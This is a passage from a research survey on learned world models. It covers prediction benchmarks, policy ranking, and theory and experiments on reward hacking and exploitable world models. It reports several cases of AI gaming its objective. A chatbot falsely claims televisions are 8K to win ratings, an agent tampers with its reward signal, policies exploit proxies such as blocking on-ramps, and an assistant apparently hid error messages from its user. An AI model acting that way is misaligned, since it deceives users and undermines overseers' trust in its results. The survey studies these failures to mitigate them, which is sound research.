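For software environments, *AgentWorldBench* tests whether a language world model can predict the next observation. To build it, *Qwen-AgentWorld* ran five frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6, on tasks from nine existing benchmarks and recorded how the real environments responded. The 2,170 test items cover the same seven kinds of environment as the paper's training data, but come from different sources. Each item contains the real history up to some turn and the agent's next action, and the world model has to predict the environment's response.

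A judge model, GPT-5.2, compares the prediction with the true response on the five dimensions used to train the Qwen model: format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality (completeness and concision). The team rescales the average to 0–100.

| Model | Overall | Terminal | Software engineering | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-AgentWorld, 397 billion parameters | 58.7 | 57.7 | 68.5 | 37.8 |
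| GPT-5.4 | 58.3 | 53.7 | 66.3 | 37.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.8 | 57.5 | 64.6 | 29.3 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld, 35 billion parameters | 56.4 | 54.0 | 65.6 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion, without world-model training | 54.7 | 55.3 | 64.4 | 30.8 |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion, without world-model training | 47.7 | 46.1 | 47.6 | 26.0 |

World-model training added 4.0 points to the large Qwen-AgentWorld model's score and 8.7 to the small one's. Every model did worst on web search, where the right response depends on web pages that keep changing. On phones, browsers and desktops, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 61.1 and the large Qwen-AgentWorld model averaged 59.7.

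The choice of judge affects these numbers. The team also tried Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judges. Gemini 3 Flash gave the highest scores and GPT-5.2 the lowest. The three judges ranked the models similarly, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.99, so the order is more reliable than the scores. Even so, neighbouring models could easily swap places, and the top two are less than half a point apart.

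Qwen-AgentWorld also had an advantage, because a judge scoring the same dimensions supplied most of its reward in the last stage of training. Some of its gain may come from learning what such judges score highly. The team reports that separate rule-based checks supported its main findings.

Because each item starts from the real history, the benchmark doesn't measure how a simulator performs when it has to build on its own mistakes. Long and colleagues tested both situations. Trace2Env, their simulator that looks things up in old records, scored 65.4 on the benchmark's terminal items, compared with 55.8 for the same language model with only a prompt. For the ALFWorld replays described earlier, they also calculated a *consistency ratio*, the success rate of the replayed actions divided by the agent's normal success rate. It was 0.91 for Trace2Env and 0.03 for the prompted simulator. The environments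 differ, so the two gaps aren't directly comparable, but a simulator with a modest lead in one-step prediction can have a very large lead over a whole task. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), measures of this kind are increasingly replacing exact word matching.

### Ranking robot policies

Developers who want to compare robot policies without running them all on hardware need a world model that predicts how often each one succeeds. Its errors can go in either direction. In *DreamTrue* (2026), the comparison world models invented successful endings for failed grasps, and the line fitted to their results was

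predicted success = 0.919 × true success + 0.087

A policy that never succeeded would therefore appear to succeed about 9% of the time. In *PrimeSim* (2026), by contrast, a publicly available video model underrated the three strongest of eight policies by 12 to 18 percentage points. The model's predictions still had a correlation of 0.91 with the true success rates, although it put several policies in the wrong order. Developers usually want to find the strongest policy, so errors in rating the top policies matter most. PrimeSim's own model ordered all eight correctly, with an average error of 2.8 points. Both papers used a conventional simulator as the ground truth.

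A world model can rank policies correctly even if its estimates of their success rates are wrong. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) points out that a ranking depends on the difference between the errors for two policies. If two policies have true success rates of 40% and 60% and the model overestimates both by 15 points, it still ranks them correctly. If it overestimates only the weaker policy, by 25 points, it reverses the ranking.

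In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) compared such a ranking with results from real robots. They trained a video world model on DROID, a large collection of real robot recordings, and ran eight publicly available policies inside it. Each run began with the first camera images of a real episode from RoboArena, a benchmark that ranks policies by people's preferences between real runs. After that, the policy chose each action from the predicted images, and the world model predicted the next ones.

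GPT-4o scored the resulting 30-second videos from 0 to 5 for progress on the task. It judged progress from two fixed cameras and checked the view from the robot's wrist for errors made by the world model, such as a vanishing object. A policy could therefore get credit for picking up the right object even if the object then disappeared.

Over 4,186 videos, the scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the real leaderboard. The rank correlation was 0.970, which is about what would result if two neighbouring policies out of the eight were swapped. Scoring each video only as a success or failure reduced the rank correlation to 0.922. The evaluation took about 100 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

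This is strong evidence for these eight policies, but the survey *Physical AI* (2026) cautions that such agreement doesn't show the world model can predict single episodes or rank new families of policies. Sampling settings can also change the ranking. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) found that some world models ranked the policy Octo above OpenVLA, the reverse of their real order, when they generated video in only two sampling steps to reduce computation. A policy trained inside the world model is harder to evaluate because it may learn to exploit the model's errors, and *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator may misrank such a policy.

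### Does learning to predict help an agent act?

Developers ultimately care about real performance after training, but it depends on more than the world model. Spieler and Behnke, for example, changed the task scores of already trained world models just by replacing the planner. Similarly, two experiments described earlier, on ALFWorld and on terminal tasks, reported that agents acted better after learning to predict their environment, but before-and-after comparisons don't show whether more accurate predictions caused the improvement.

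Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, tested this by giving agents the wrong things to predict. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with seven billion parameters, on 20,000 recorded moves from ALFWorld. For each move, a copy received the history and an action and wrote a prediction of the next observation. It earned no reward for completing tasks. The runs differed only in how they rewarded the predictions:

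- With true targets, a prediction earned 1 if its meaning was close enough to the real next observation, and 0 otherwise.
- With mismatched targets, the comparison was with a real observation from a different move.
- With coin flips, the reward was 1 or 0 at random, whatever the model wrote.

The copies then played the game, making 64 attempts at each task and receiving a list of the allowed actions at every step. A judge model checked their predictions on 1,200 new moves.

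| Training | Correct predictions | Success in a single attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts | Steps spent in loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% | 24.7% |
| True targets | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% | 3.3% |
| Mismatched targets | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% | 2.1% |
| Coin flips | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% | 1.9% |

Training on true targets raised single-attempt success by 25.8 points. Mismatched targets produced 89% of that gain, even though they made the model much worse at prediction, and coin-flip rewards produced 73%. Much of the improvement seems to come from simpler changes in behaviour. The untrained model failed to carry out a valid action in 63% of its steps, compared with 14% to 20% for the trained copies. The trained copies also compared alternative actions more often and rarely got stuck in loops. The experiments don't show why random rewards would cause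 these changes.

Training on correct targets made a single attempt more likely to succeed, but the advantage over mismatched targets disappeared by eight attempts. When Che and colleagues removed the list of allowed actions, the copy trained on correct targets succeeded in 9.0% of single attempts, compared with 14.5% for the copy trained on mismatched targets and 14.3% for the copy trained on coin flips.

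Shuffling the rewards among eight predictions for the same move lowered single-attempt success from 37.3% to 28.4% with true targets and from 34.6% to 31.7% with mismatched ones. So even rewarding a prediction for resembling the wrong observation helped, perhaps because it taught the model the game's vocabulary.

The pattern held for a second training method, in which the model learned from a teacher shown either the true observation or a mismatched one. Single-attempt success was 29.3% with true observations and 26.7% with mismatched ones. In ScienceWorld, a text game about experiments, no copy succeeded in more than 1.7% of single attempts, so that result adds little evidence. On VisualWebArena, a set of web tasks with screenshots, coin-flip training raised the share of tasks solved at least once from 34.8% to 39.8%, but the team didn't train a copy on true targets for that benchmark.

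These results show that an agent can benefit from a prediction exercise without learning to predict better, so studies of such training need a control with mismatched targets. Accurate prediction may still be useful. Che and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Gupta and colleagues in which models that represented a Rubik's cube's state more accurately gained more from later training. Che and colleagues' main results also come from one small model in text games. A larger model that already gives valid commands and rarely gets stuck in loops has less to gain from these side effects, so the correctness of the targets might account for more of any improvement. Che and colleagues' confidence intervals reflect variation between tasks, not between repeated training runs, so the 2.7-point gap between true and mismatched targets may be partly due to chance.

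Che and colleagues' control does not test the value of a separate simulator. Their agents practised prediction and then acted in the real game, so they never had to act on a wrong prediction from training. An agent trained inside a simulator receives the simulator's output as its next observation, and a mismatched output might put it in the wrong room. The prompted ALFWorld simulator shows how much damage such errors can do, and the Qwen team's OpenClaw experiment also suggested that simulator quality matters. A closer equivalent of Che and colleagues' control would be to train agents in a deliberately corrupted simulator and measure how much of the gain remains.

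## When an imperfect model must misrank policies

The world model in the RoboWorld experiment ranked eight robot policies in nearly the right order. Training compares far more policies, and theorists have proved that an imperfect reward model or world model can almost never rank all of them correctly.

### Hackable and exploitable pairs

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions *hackable* if there are policies A and B such that A has the higher expected return under one reward function and B has the higher expected return under the other:

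J₁(A) > J₁(B) and J₂(B) > J₂(A)

J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two reward functions in the same environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies the same test to world models. Two transition models are *exploitable* if the inequalities hold when J₁ and J₂ are instead the expected returns under the two models with the same reward function. A tie doesn't count as a disagreement. Both definitions depend on which policies are considered.

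Suppose a household robot can clean the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values twice as much. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable if the robot simply picks which rooms to clean. It ties some options that the owner values differently, but it never ranks an option above one the owner prefers.

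The same proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. One policy might clean only the attic with 50% probability and otherwise clean nothing, while another always cleans only the kitchen. The owner values these policies at 0.5 and 1, but their proxy rewards are 0.5 and 0, so the proxy ranks them in the wrong order.

### Why some pair must come out reversed

If a robot's policy consists of two probabilities, x and y, each policy is a point on a square, and its expected return can be plotted as the height of a surface above that point. Two models of the same task give two surfaces.

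Suppose that near some point the return in one landscape rises by 1 per unit of x and doesn't depend on y, while in the other it rises by 1 per unit of x and by 1 per unit of y. Raising x by 0.01 and lowering y by 0.02 adds 0.01 to the return in the first landscape and subtracts 0.01 in the second, so the policies before and after this step are a misranked pair. Such a step exists wherever the two uphill directions differ, even slightly. If the directions match everywhere, the landscapes rank all policies in the same order.

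The argument needs a set of policies that contains an *open region*, meaning some policy together with every policy that differs from it slightly in any direction. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that, on any such set, two models must rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, unless one model is *trivial* or the two are *equivalent*. The paper calls this disagreement a *value inversion*. A trivial model gives every policy the same return. Equivalent models rank all policies in the same order, as a reward function and its potential-shaped version do. The theorem covers both reward models and world models, and Skalse and colleagues had already proved the result for rewards.

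The proof also rules out models that agree throughout one small region and disagree elsewhere. Expected return is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, so its values in any small region determine it everywhere.

The problem remains if we consider only policies within some margin ε of the best return, or only nearly deterministic policies, because each set contains an open region. If the margin is measured in true return, though, choosing the worse of two policies within it lowers the true return by at most ε.

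### Where rewards and world models differ

Expected return is linear in the reward, so averaging two reward functions averages the returns, but averaging two world models doesn't. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step until it breaks down, and γ = 0.9. A model in which it always survives predicts a return of 10, and a model in which it has an 80% chance of surviving each step predicts 3.6. The average of these returns is 6.8, but the average of the two models, in which the robot has a 90% chance of surviving each step, predicts only 5.3. The original proof for rewards relies on linearity, so the proof for world models uses the uphill directions instead.

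The difference matters when developers choose from a finite list of policies, such as the saved versions of a chatbot. Skalse and colleagues proved that, for any reward function and almost any such list, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the reward function. One can find such a proxy by gradually changing the reward function until two policies are about to swap places. At that point the proxy ranks those two policies equally, but it doesn't reverse the order of any pair. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from the original theorem. If each policy is described by how often it takes each action in each state, these descriptions must not all lie on one line. Otherwise, a tie between two policies would be a tie between all of them.

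World models have no such guarantee. The paper's counterexample can be pictured as two rooms with two buttons each. A robot is equally likely to start in either room, and it gets a reward of 1 for pressing the left button in room 1 or the right button in room 2. One policy always presses the rewarded button, another never does, and a third always presses left. Wherever the buttons send the robot, the first policy gets the maximum reward, the second gets nothing, and the third gets something in between. All world models therefore rank the three policies identically, so no non-equivalent pair exists, and no error in the world model could mislead someone choosing among these policies. The paper leaves open whether simple conditions could guarantee a safe but non-equivalent world model for other lists of policies.

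Any case of exploiting a world model can be turned into a case of reward hacking. Suppose a world model ranks a policy that drives at a wall above a better policy that takes the real route. We can reproduce this misranking in the real maze with a new reward that scores each action in each cell by how much more often the wall policy takes it there than the better policy does. The wall policy then earns more than the better policy under the new reward, but less under the original one. This construction reproduces only one misranking and requires knowing how both policies behave in the real maze, so it is useful for proofs.

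The reverse isn't always possible. A reward for pressing left in any room and a reward for pressing right in any room rank two policies, one that always presses left and one that always presses right, in opposite orders. No change to the world model can reverse the ranking this way, because neither policy's return depends on what happens after the button press.

### How far ahead planning is safe

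Developers may not mind small misrankings, so *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* counts a pair of policies only if the two models rank them in opposite orders, each by a margin of more than a tolerance ε. For any such pair, the differences between the two models' returns for each policy must add up to more than 2ε, so at least one difference exceeds ε. No such pair exists if the two models' returns differ by at most ε for every policy.

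The size of the disagreement depends on the accuracy of single steps and on how heavily future rewards are discounted. Let δ be the largest gap, over all states and actions, between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of next states. If a world model gives the maze robot a 9% chance of slipping when the true chance is 10%, and is at least that accurate everywhere, δ is at most 0.01. The *effective horizon*, h = 1/(1 − γ), is the sum of the discount weights over all steps. With rewards between 0 and 1, no return can exceed h.

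In the worst case, the world model predicts a reward of 1 at every step, while in reality each step carries a chance δ of entering a state that never pays again. The predicted return is h and the real one is h/[1 + (h − 1)δ]. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) supplies the matching limit, that no world model with the same δ can do worse:

largest error in return = h − h/[1 + (h − 1)δ]

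Setting this error equal to ε and solving for h gives the *safe horizon*:

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, this is (2 + √400)/2 = 11, which corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.91. As a check, if the predicted return is 11, the true return is 11/1.1 = 10, an error of exactly 1.

| Worst-case transition error δ | Safe horizon for ε = 1 | Discount factor |
|---|---|---|
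| 0.1 | 4.2 steps | 0.76 |
| 0.01 | 11 steps | 0.91 |
| 0.001 | 32.6 steps | 0.97 |
| 0.0001 | 101 steps | 0.99 |

Looking ten times as far ahead requires a model roughly a hundred times as accurate. At a discount factor of 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the largest possible error is about 50, half the maximum return.

Most world models misrank policies by less than the worst case. For two exploitable pairs with three states and γ = 0.9, the formula gives maximum misrankings of 8.8 and 8.5, but the actual ones were 0.66 and 4.35. The pair with the larger δ (0.81 against 0.64) had the smaller misranking.

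Part of the reason is that δ counts errors that don't affect returns. Dann and colleagues give the example of a television showing static in the background. A simulator that ignores the static predicts the scene badly but gives every policy its exact return. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proved that δ can reach its maximum of 1 while every return is exact, and that an arbitrarily small δ can reverse the ranking of two nearly tied actions.

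Measuring δ also takes many trials, since it covers every action in every state. By a general bound that Zhu and colleagues use, confirming with 95% confidence that the error is at most 0.01 in the 25-cell maze would take about 132,000 trials of each action in each cell, or 13 million in all. Knowing that the robot can reach only neighbouring cells would reduce the number.

Zhu and colleagues instead check one proposed policy change at a time. They accept it only if the predicted gain exceeds the combined possible error in the two predicted returns, counting only errors in the situations each policy actually reaches. If the predicted gain is 2 and each return could be off by up to 0.6, the real gain is at least 0.8. On three tests of tool use, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model succeeded 63.5% of the time on its own, 50.8% when it always followed its world model, and 91.6% with a version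 of this rule.

Dann and colleagues' training method also avoids δ. It minimises the largest error in return for any policy, and if that error fell below ε, no misranking larger than ε could remain, whatever the horizon.

### Misranked pairs that training may never meet

The theorems guarantee that a misranked pair exists, but not that training will move from the better policy to the worse one or that the loss would be large. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". For example, a reward for washing dishes is hackable simply because it gives no credit for solving climate change, though a dishwashing robot is very unlikely to find a policy that does so. They chose a strict definition because nobody can predict which policies training will pass through, and behaviour sometimes changes abruptly. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes the related point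 that knowing a proxy is hackable doesn't tell us whether the trained policy will do well or badly.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often optimising a proxy eventually lowers the true return. They generated small environments, including grids, trees and random transition tables. For each pair of random reward functions, one served as the true reward and mixtures of the two served as proxies. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true return rose and then fell as optimisation grew stronger. Almost any proxy that differs from the true reward is hackable, so most hackable proxies in these experiments did not cause this decline. The rate may be different for rewards learned from people, and the overoptimisation measured in language models suggests that declines are common with those rewards.

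Karwowski and colleagues explain the decline in true return geometrically. The visit frequencies that policies can achieve form a solid with flat faces. Optimisation moves in the proxy's direction until it meets a face, then slides along it. The first stretch usually improves the true return as well, but the slide can reduce it. They also derive a stopping rule that provably avoids the decline.

### Correlated proxies

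Laidlaw and colleagues count optimisation as hacking only when it leaves the policy worse than a *base policy*, such as the chatbot before reinforcement learning. Their proxy needs only a positive correlation, r, with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this definition is less strict than Skalse and colleagues'. A proxy can meet the correlation requirement even if it misranks many pairs of policies.

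In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars share a road with human drivers, and average speed is used as a proxy for short journey times. Under ordinary driving, journeys are shorter when average speed is higher. A policy optimised for speed learns to block the on-ramps, which keeps highway traffic moving freely but stops the cars on the ramps from ever reaching their destinations.

The minimum gain that they prove can be written as a formula. With gains measured in standard deviations of each reward under the base policy,

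true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)] / r

where χ² is the divergence between the two policies' distributions of visited states and actions. With r = 0.9, a proxy gain of 0.4 and χ² = 0.25, the true gain is at least 0.20. With r = 0.5, the lower limit is −0.07, so the policy could be worse than the base policy. Maximising the right-hand side amounts to optimising the proxy with the χ² penalty described earlier.

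The experiments compared this penalty with the usual KL penalty on actions. The scores are true rewards, so higher is better, and the traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
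| Blood glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |

The glucose task shows why states matter. Giving slightly less insulin at each step saves money and barely changes the distribution of actions, but over time it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives single replies, a penalty on actions is enough. The small advantage of χ² in RLHF is within the variation between runs.

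The guarantee applies only if the base policy has some chance of doing everything the new policy does, so it can't certify a completely new strategy. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct cases in which some policy is better under both rewards but the lower limit never rises above zero. They used the true reward, which developers don't have, to choose each penalty's strength.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward function that has the assumed correlation with the proxy and optimise the policy for the worst of them. Their lower limit is tighter, at 0.23 instead of 0.20 in the example with r = 0.9. They also found that policies trained with the earlier method still visited states the base policy never reaches, because the network that estimates the divergence had too little training. Training it longer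 reduced these visits.

Their method still needs a value for r. They tried several and kept the one with the best worst-case return, which was 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for glucose. This doesn't tell us the real correlation. Measuring that would require true rewards for a sample of the base policy's behaviour, which for a chatbot means asking people to judge its responses.

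## Human feedback combined with a learned world model

Developers who use a reward model and a world model together have to decide what to show the people who give feedback. They can show behaviour that a world model has only predicted, a conversation together with its simulated consequences, or two of the world model's predictions.

| Loop | What goes in | What the evaluator does | What comes out |
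|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on imagined behaviour | Records of earlier behaviour, which train a world model | Labels or compares predicted runs | A reward model, and a policy that plans with both models |
| Hindsight simulation | A chatbot's conversations and a simulator of what follows | Compares conversations after seeing how they turn out | A chatbot trained on those preferences |
| Preferences about dynamics | A world model that contains errors | Picks the more realistic of two predictions | A corrected world model |

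### Judging runs that never happened

When people compare clips of an agent's real behaviour, the agent must do something unsafe, such as driving off a cliff, before anyone can rate it badly. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReQueST, a method that avoids this by training a world model on recorded behaviour and using it to compose short trajectories. A user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and the labels train an ensemble of reward models. The system then composes new trajectories with the improved reward models, and the cycle repeats until the user is satisfied. An agent acts in the real environment only after this, planning with the world model and the reward models.

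The system looks for four kinds of trajectory. Some make the reward models disagree, and some are simply unlike anything the user has labelled. Others have the highest predicted reward, so that the user can catch reward hacking before deployment, or the lowest, so that the user can confirm what is dangerous. Each trajectory τ maximises

J(τ) + λ × ln p(τ)

where J measures one of these four qualities and p(τ) is the probability that the world model gives the trajectory. A large λ keeps the trajectories realistic, and with λ = 0 the system may compose something that could never happen.

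In one test, the agent trained in the corner of a square far from a trap and was then moved to the corner beside it. ReQueST's reward model recognised every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap. Methods that used only the agent's real runs as queries learned nothing about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. Reddy and colleagues designed this task to favour composed queries, and a program supplied the labels. ReQueST also succeeded on this task only with λ = 0, so a realistic world model contributed little. In a car-racing game, strictly realistic trajectories worked best.

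*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma et al., 2022) repeated the experiment with real people and a first-person 3D view. The agent had to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate that the agent opened by stepping on a button. In one version of the arena, the agent could fall off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring while trying to stay safe, which produced about 10 million frames for the world model. A contractor then watched clips generated by the world model and used the mouse to draw a curve between −1 and 1 for each one, showing how well the agent was doing at every moment. The first 500 sketches covered random behaviour and took eight hours. Another 200 covered clips that the first reward model rated very high or very low, and took two hours.

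The resulting agent ate two apples on average, compared with one for an agent moving at random. A standard reinforcement learning agent, trained on the true reward, ate all three but fell off the edge more than 900 times while learning, even in the best case. Across arena sizes, ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events, and contractors' mistakes caused all of those that happened during training. When the team removed every recording that contained a fall and repeated the process, the agent was about as safe. It could still learn to avoid the edge because people gave low scores for getting close to it.

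A second arena tested whether the agent would tamper with its own reward. The distance between two blocks in the arena set the reward for a standard agent, which pushed the blocks apart and collected a high reward without eating apples. Only ReQueST's agent did the task, because its reward came from a model of people's sketches and people had marked the blocks as off limits.

The feedback did not define the whole task, however. Contractors scored closeness to an apple, so the best policy would have been to stand next to one. The team therefore programmed a bonus of 100 for the sudden drop in predicted reward when an apple disappears. Rahtz and colleagues point out that the method relies on warning signs. A robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor goes from safe to disastrous almost at once, so there may be no nearly unsafe state for people to mark. The method also fails if people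 can't recognise the danger when they see it.

### Fewer trials and fewer labels

Labelling every moment of a clip is laborious, so Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, ask people only which of two simulated runs is better. The runs come from their planner, MoP-RL, which searches in rounds, each time sampling new action sequences around those with the highest predicted reward. The early rounds contain varied behaviour, and the later ones contain behaviour that the current reward model predicts people want. The system asks about the pairs for which an answer should be most informative about the reward.

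In a simple maze with 60 preference queries, MoP-RL reached the goal every time after 30 training runs in the environment. PEBBLE, a method without a world model, succeeded 6.3% of the time after 50 runs and needed 200 to reach 100%. But MoP-RL had already used 1,000 exploratory runs to train its world model, while PEBBLE had used 150 runs for exploration. For one user, the totals are 1,030 runs for MoP-RL and 350 for PEBBLE. If both methods could reuse their exploration for later users, their totals would be equal at five users, and MoP-RL would need fewer runs from the sixth user on. The world model therefore reduces the total number of runs when several people with different preferences share the same robot.

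The comparison was fairer in a version of the maze where the agent saw only images. After 2,000 exploratory runs each and 1,000 queries, MoP-RL succeeded 25% of the time and PEBBLE never did, although PEBBLE had four times as many training runs. Ten imperfect demonstrations raised MoP-RL's success rate to 68.8%. MoP-RL learned to imitate the demonstrations, then ran the imitation inside the world model with different amounts of random error. It labeled the less random run as better, which produced preferences without queries. A program that never made mistakes supplied all the other preferences.

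Learning about dynamics can also help a reward model without any planning in a world model. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia et al., 2024) trains the reward model on a second task, predicting a compressed version of the next state from the current state and action. This task needs no labels, so every step the policy takes becomes training data. The reward is then computed from the learned features. The idea is that people judge outcomes, so a reward model that has learned that two actions lead to the same state can apply one label to both.

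The team reports that their method performed as well with 50 labels as existing methods did with 500 on three simulated locomotion tasks. The scores below are returns averaged over training, where 1 is the return of a policy trained on the true reward. The two dynamics-aware columns differ only in how training compares the predicted state with the real one.

| Task | PEBBLE, 500 labels | PEBBLE, 50 labels | Dynamics-aware (distillation), 50 labels | Dynamics-aware (contrastive), 50 labels |
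|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Four-legged walking | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Running | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

With 50 labels, the better variant averaged 0.65, close to the 0.72 reached with 500 labels and about twice what PEBBLE achieved with 50. A different extra task, based on altered images, barely helped when labels were scarce, which suggests that the gains came from learning the dynamics. Gains were smaller when a robot arm handled objects, and the distillation variant failed there because successive observations looked too similar. Simulated teachers gave all the labels.

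### Showing evaluators what happens next

A person who rates a chatbot's advice at the end of a conversation is partly rating their own forecast of how the advice will turn out, and the chatbot's words influence that forecast. The user can't see the outcome because it hasn't happened yet, whereas the assistant described earlier, which hid error messages, exploited a gap in what its user could see of past events.

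Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, give the example of a shopper who needs an 8K television when none of the three on offer is 8K. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them were. The shopper is pleased with this answer at first, but unhappy when the television arrives and is not 8K.

Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation delays the rating until the evaluator has seen a simulated outcome. A simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy. A language model acting as the world model then predicts what happens next, for example that the chosen television can't show 8K. The evaluator compares the whole episode, including this outcome, with another one and picks the better. The chatbot is then trained on these preferences with PPO or DPO, as in ordinary RLHF.

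The team measured both satisfaction and *true utility*. True utility is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the purchase fails the customer's requirement. For a suitable purchase, it is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so a customer who pays $800 when a suitable set cost $600 scores 0.75. In the 8K example, the lie leads to a score of −1 and the honest answer to 0. An evaluator may well prefer the lie when judging before the purchase, but has good reason to prefer the honest answer when judging afterwards.

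Liang and colleagues trained two small Llama models as shopping, restaurant and course advisers, with 10,000 preference pairs for each role. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model served as both the evaluator and the world model. With immediate feedback on the shopping task, satisfaction rose steadily through training while true utility fell below zero. With hindsight feedback, both rose and utility ended above zero, even when the evaluator saw only part of the outcome, as a real customer might. The shopping adviser trained on immediate feedback also did worse than the original model on tests of truthfulness, invented facts and flattery, while the hindsight version did better.

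The evaluators in training were simulated, but the team also ran an online study with people. The hindsight-trained assistants consistently gave participants higher utility and satisfaction. People seem to value honest advice once they have experienced the results, though critics might expect it to please them less.

The simulator will sometimes be wrong, but Liang and colleagues argue that its errors do less harm than they might seem to. In ordinary RLHF, the evaluator's forecast depends on what the chatbot said, so the chatbot can raise its reward by making the forecast more optimistic. The chatbot can't do this with a simulator that has no access to the conversation. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a certain television will break within a year, its prediction stays the same whatever the chatbot says, so lying about the television doesn't raise the reward.

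This removes the incentive to mislead the user, but model exploitation is still possible. If the simulator wrongly predicts that an unreliable television will last ten years, recommending it will earn good ratings, and training will favour that recommendation. The protection also disappears if the simulator takes the chatbot's claims as input and treats them as true. In these experiments, the outcome depended mostly on whether the chosen product had the required feature, so the simulator had little room for error. The consequences of medical or financial advice are much harder to simulate.

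### Asking which run is realistic

When the world model is wrong, whether human feedback repairs or reinforces the error depends on how the question is worded. Suppose the maze robot's world model produces a seven-move run along the corridors and a three-move run through a wall. A person asked which run is better may choose the shorter one, and a reward model fitted to that answer will encourage the policy to exploit the error. The same person will reject that run if asked which is more realistic.

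Bhamidipaty and colleagues use answers to the second question to train the world model directly. They keep the Bradley–Terry formula but replace the reward with the trajectory's log-likelihood, the same sum that ordinary world-model training maximises:

ℓ(run) = Σ ln p(s′ | s, a)

P(run A judged more realistic than run B) = σ(ℓ(A) − ℓ(B))

Suppose a robot drives at a wall, and the world model gives a probability of 0.6 to passing through and 0.4 to staying put. The difference in log-likelihood is ln 0.4 − ln 0.6 = −0.41, so the model predicts a 40% chance that a person will call staying put more realistic. If the person does, the loss is 0.92, and training moves probability from passing through to staying put. This correction doesn't require anyone to drive a real robot at a wall or demonstrate the right route.

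Such answers are more useful for ruling out impossible events than for estimating probabilities. On the maze's slippery floor, a person comparing a successful move with a slip might always call the successful move more realistic. Minimizing the loss would then push the predicted chance of slipping towards zero, even though the robot slips one time in ten.

The labels also carry little information. A comparison shows only which of two predictions is closer, and both may be wrong, whereas a recorded transition contains the actual outcome. In small puzzle games, a world model trained from scratch on comparisons needed about a million labels to reach a similar error to one trained on a thousand observed transitions. The approach therefore makes more sense for repairing an existing model than for training one from scratch.

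RENEW, the repair method, asks about the states where the world model is most uncertain. Three copies of the model make predictions, and RENEW picks starting states more often where those predictions disagree. It then predicts outcomes from those states, asks which is more realistic, retrains the model, and measures the disagreement again. Each question covers a single step so that earlier errors don't affect the comparison. An uncertainty penalty would teach a policy to avoid these states, whereas RENEW tries to make the model's predictions there safe to use.

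The team tested it on mazes of four sizes. Each test started from models trained on 500 recorded transitions per copy and used 1,600 labels. The figures are the share of moves the world model predicted correctly.

| Maze | Before repair | Untargeted questions | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

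The advantage of targeting shrinks from 6.8 points in the smallest maze to 1.7 in the largest, where the confidence intervals overlap. One reason may be that 1,600 labels provide 16 for each cell and direction in the smallest maze but only one in the largest. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 100,000 untargeted labels made the pretrained model slightly worse, apparently by overwriting what it had already learned correctly, while RENEW improved it.

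Untargeted questions gave lower errors than targeted ones on two continuous control tasks when each question offered two candidates. This was probably because the tasks were small enough for random questions to cover and disagreement between the copies predicted error poorly.

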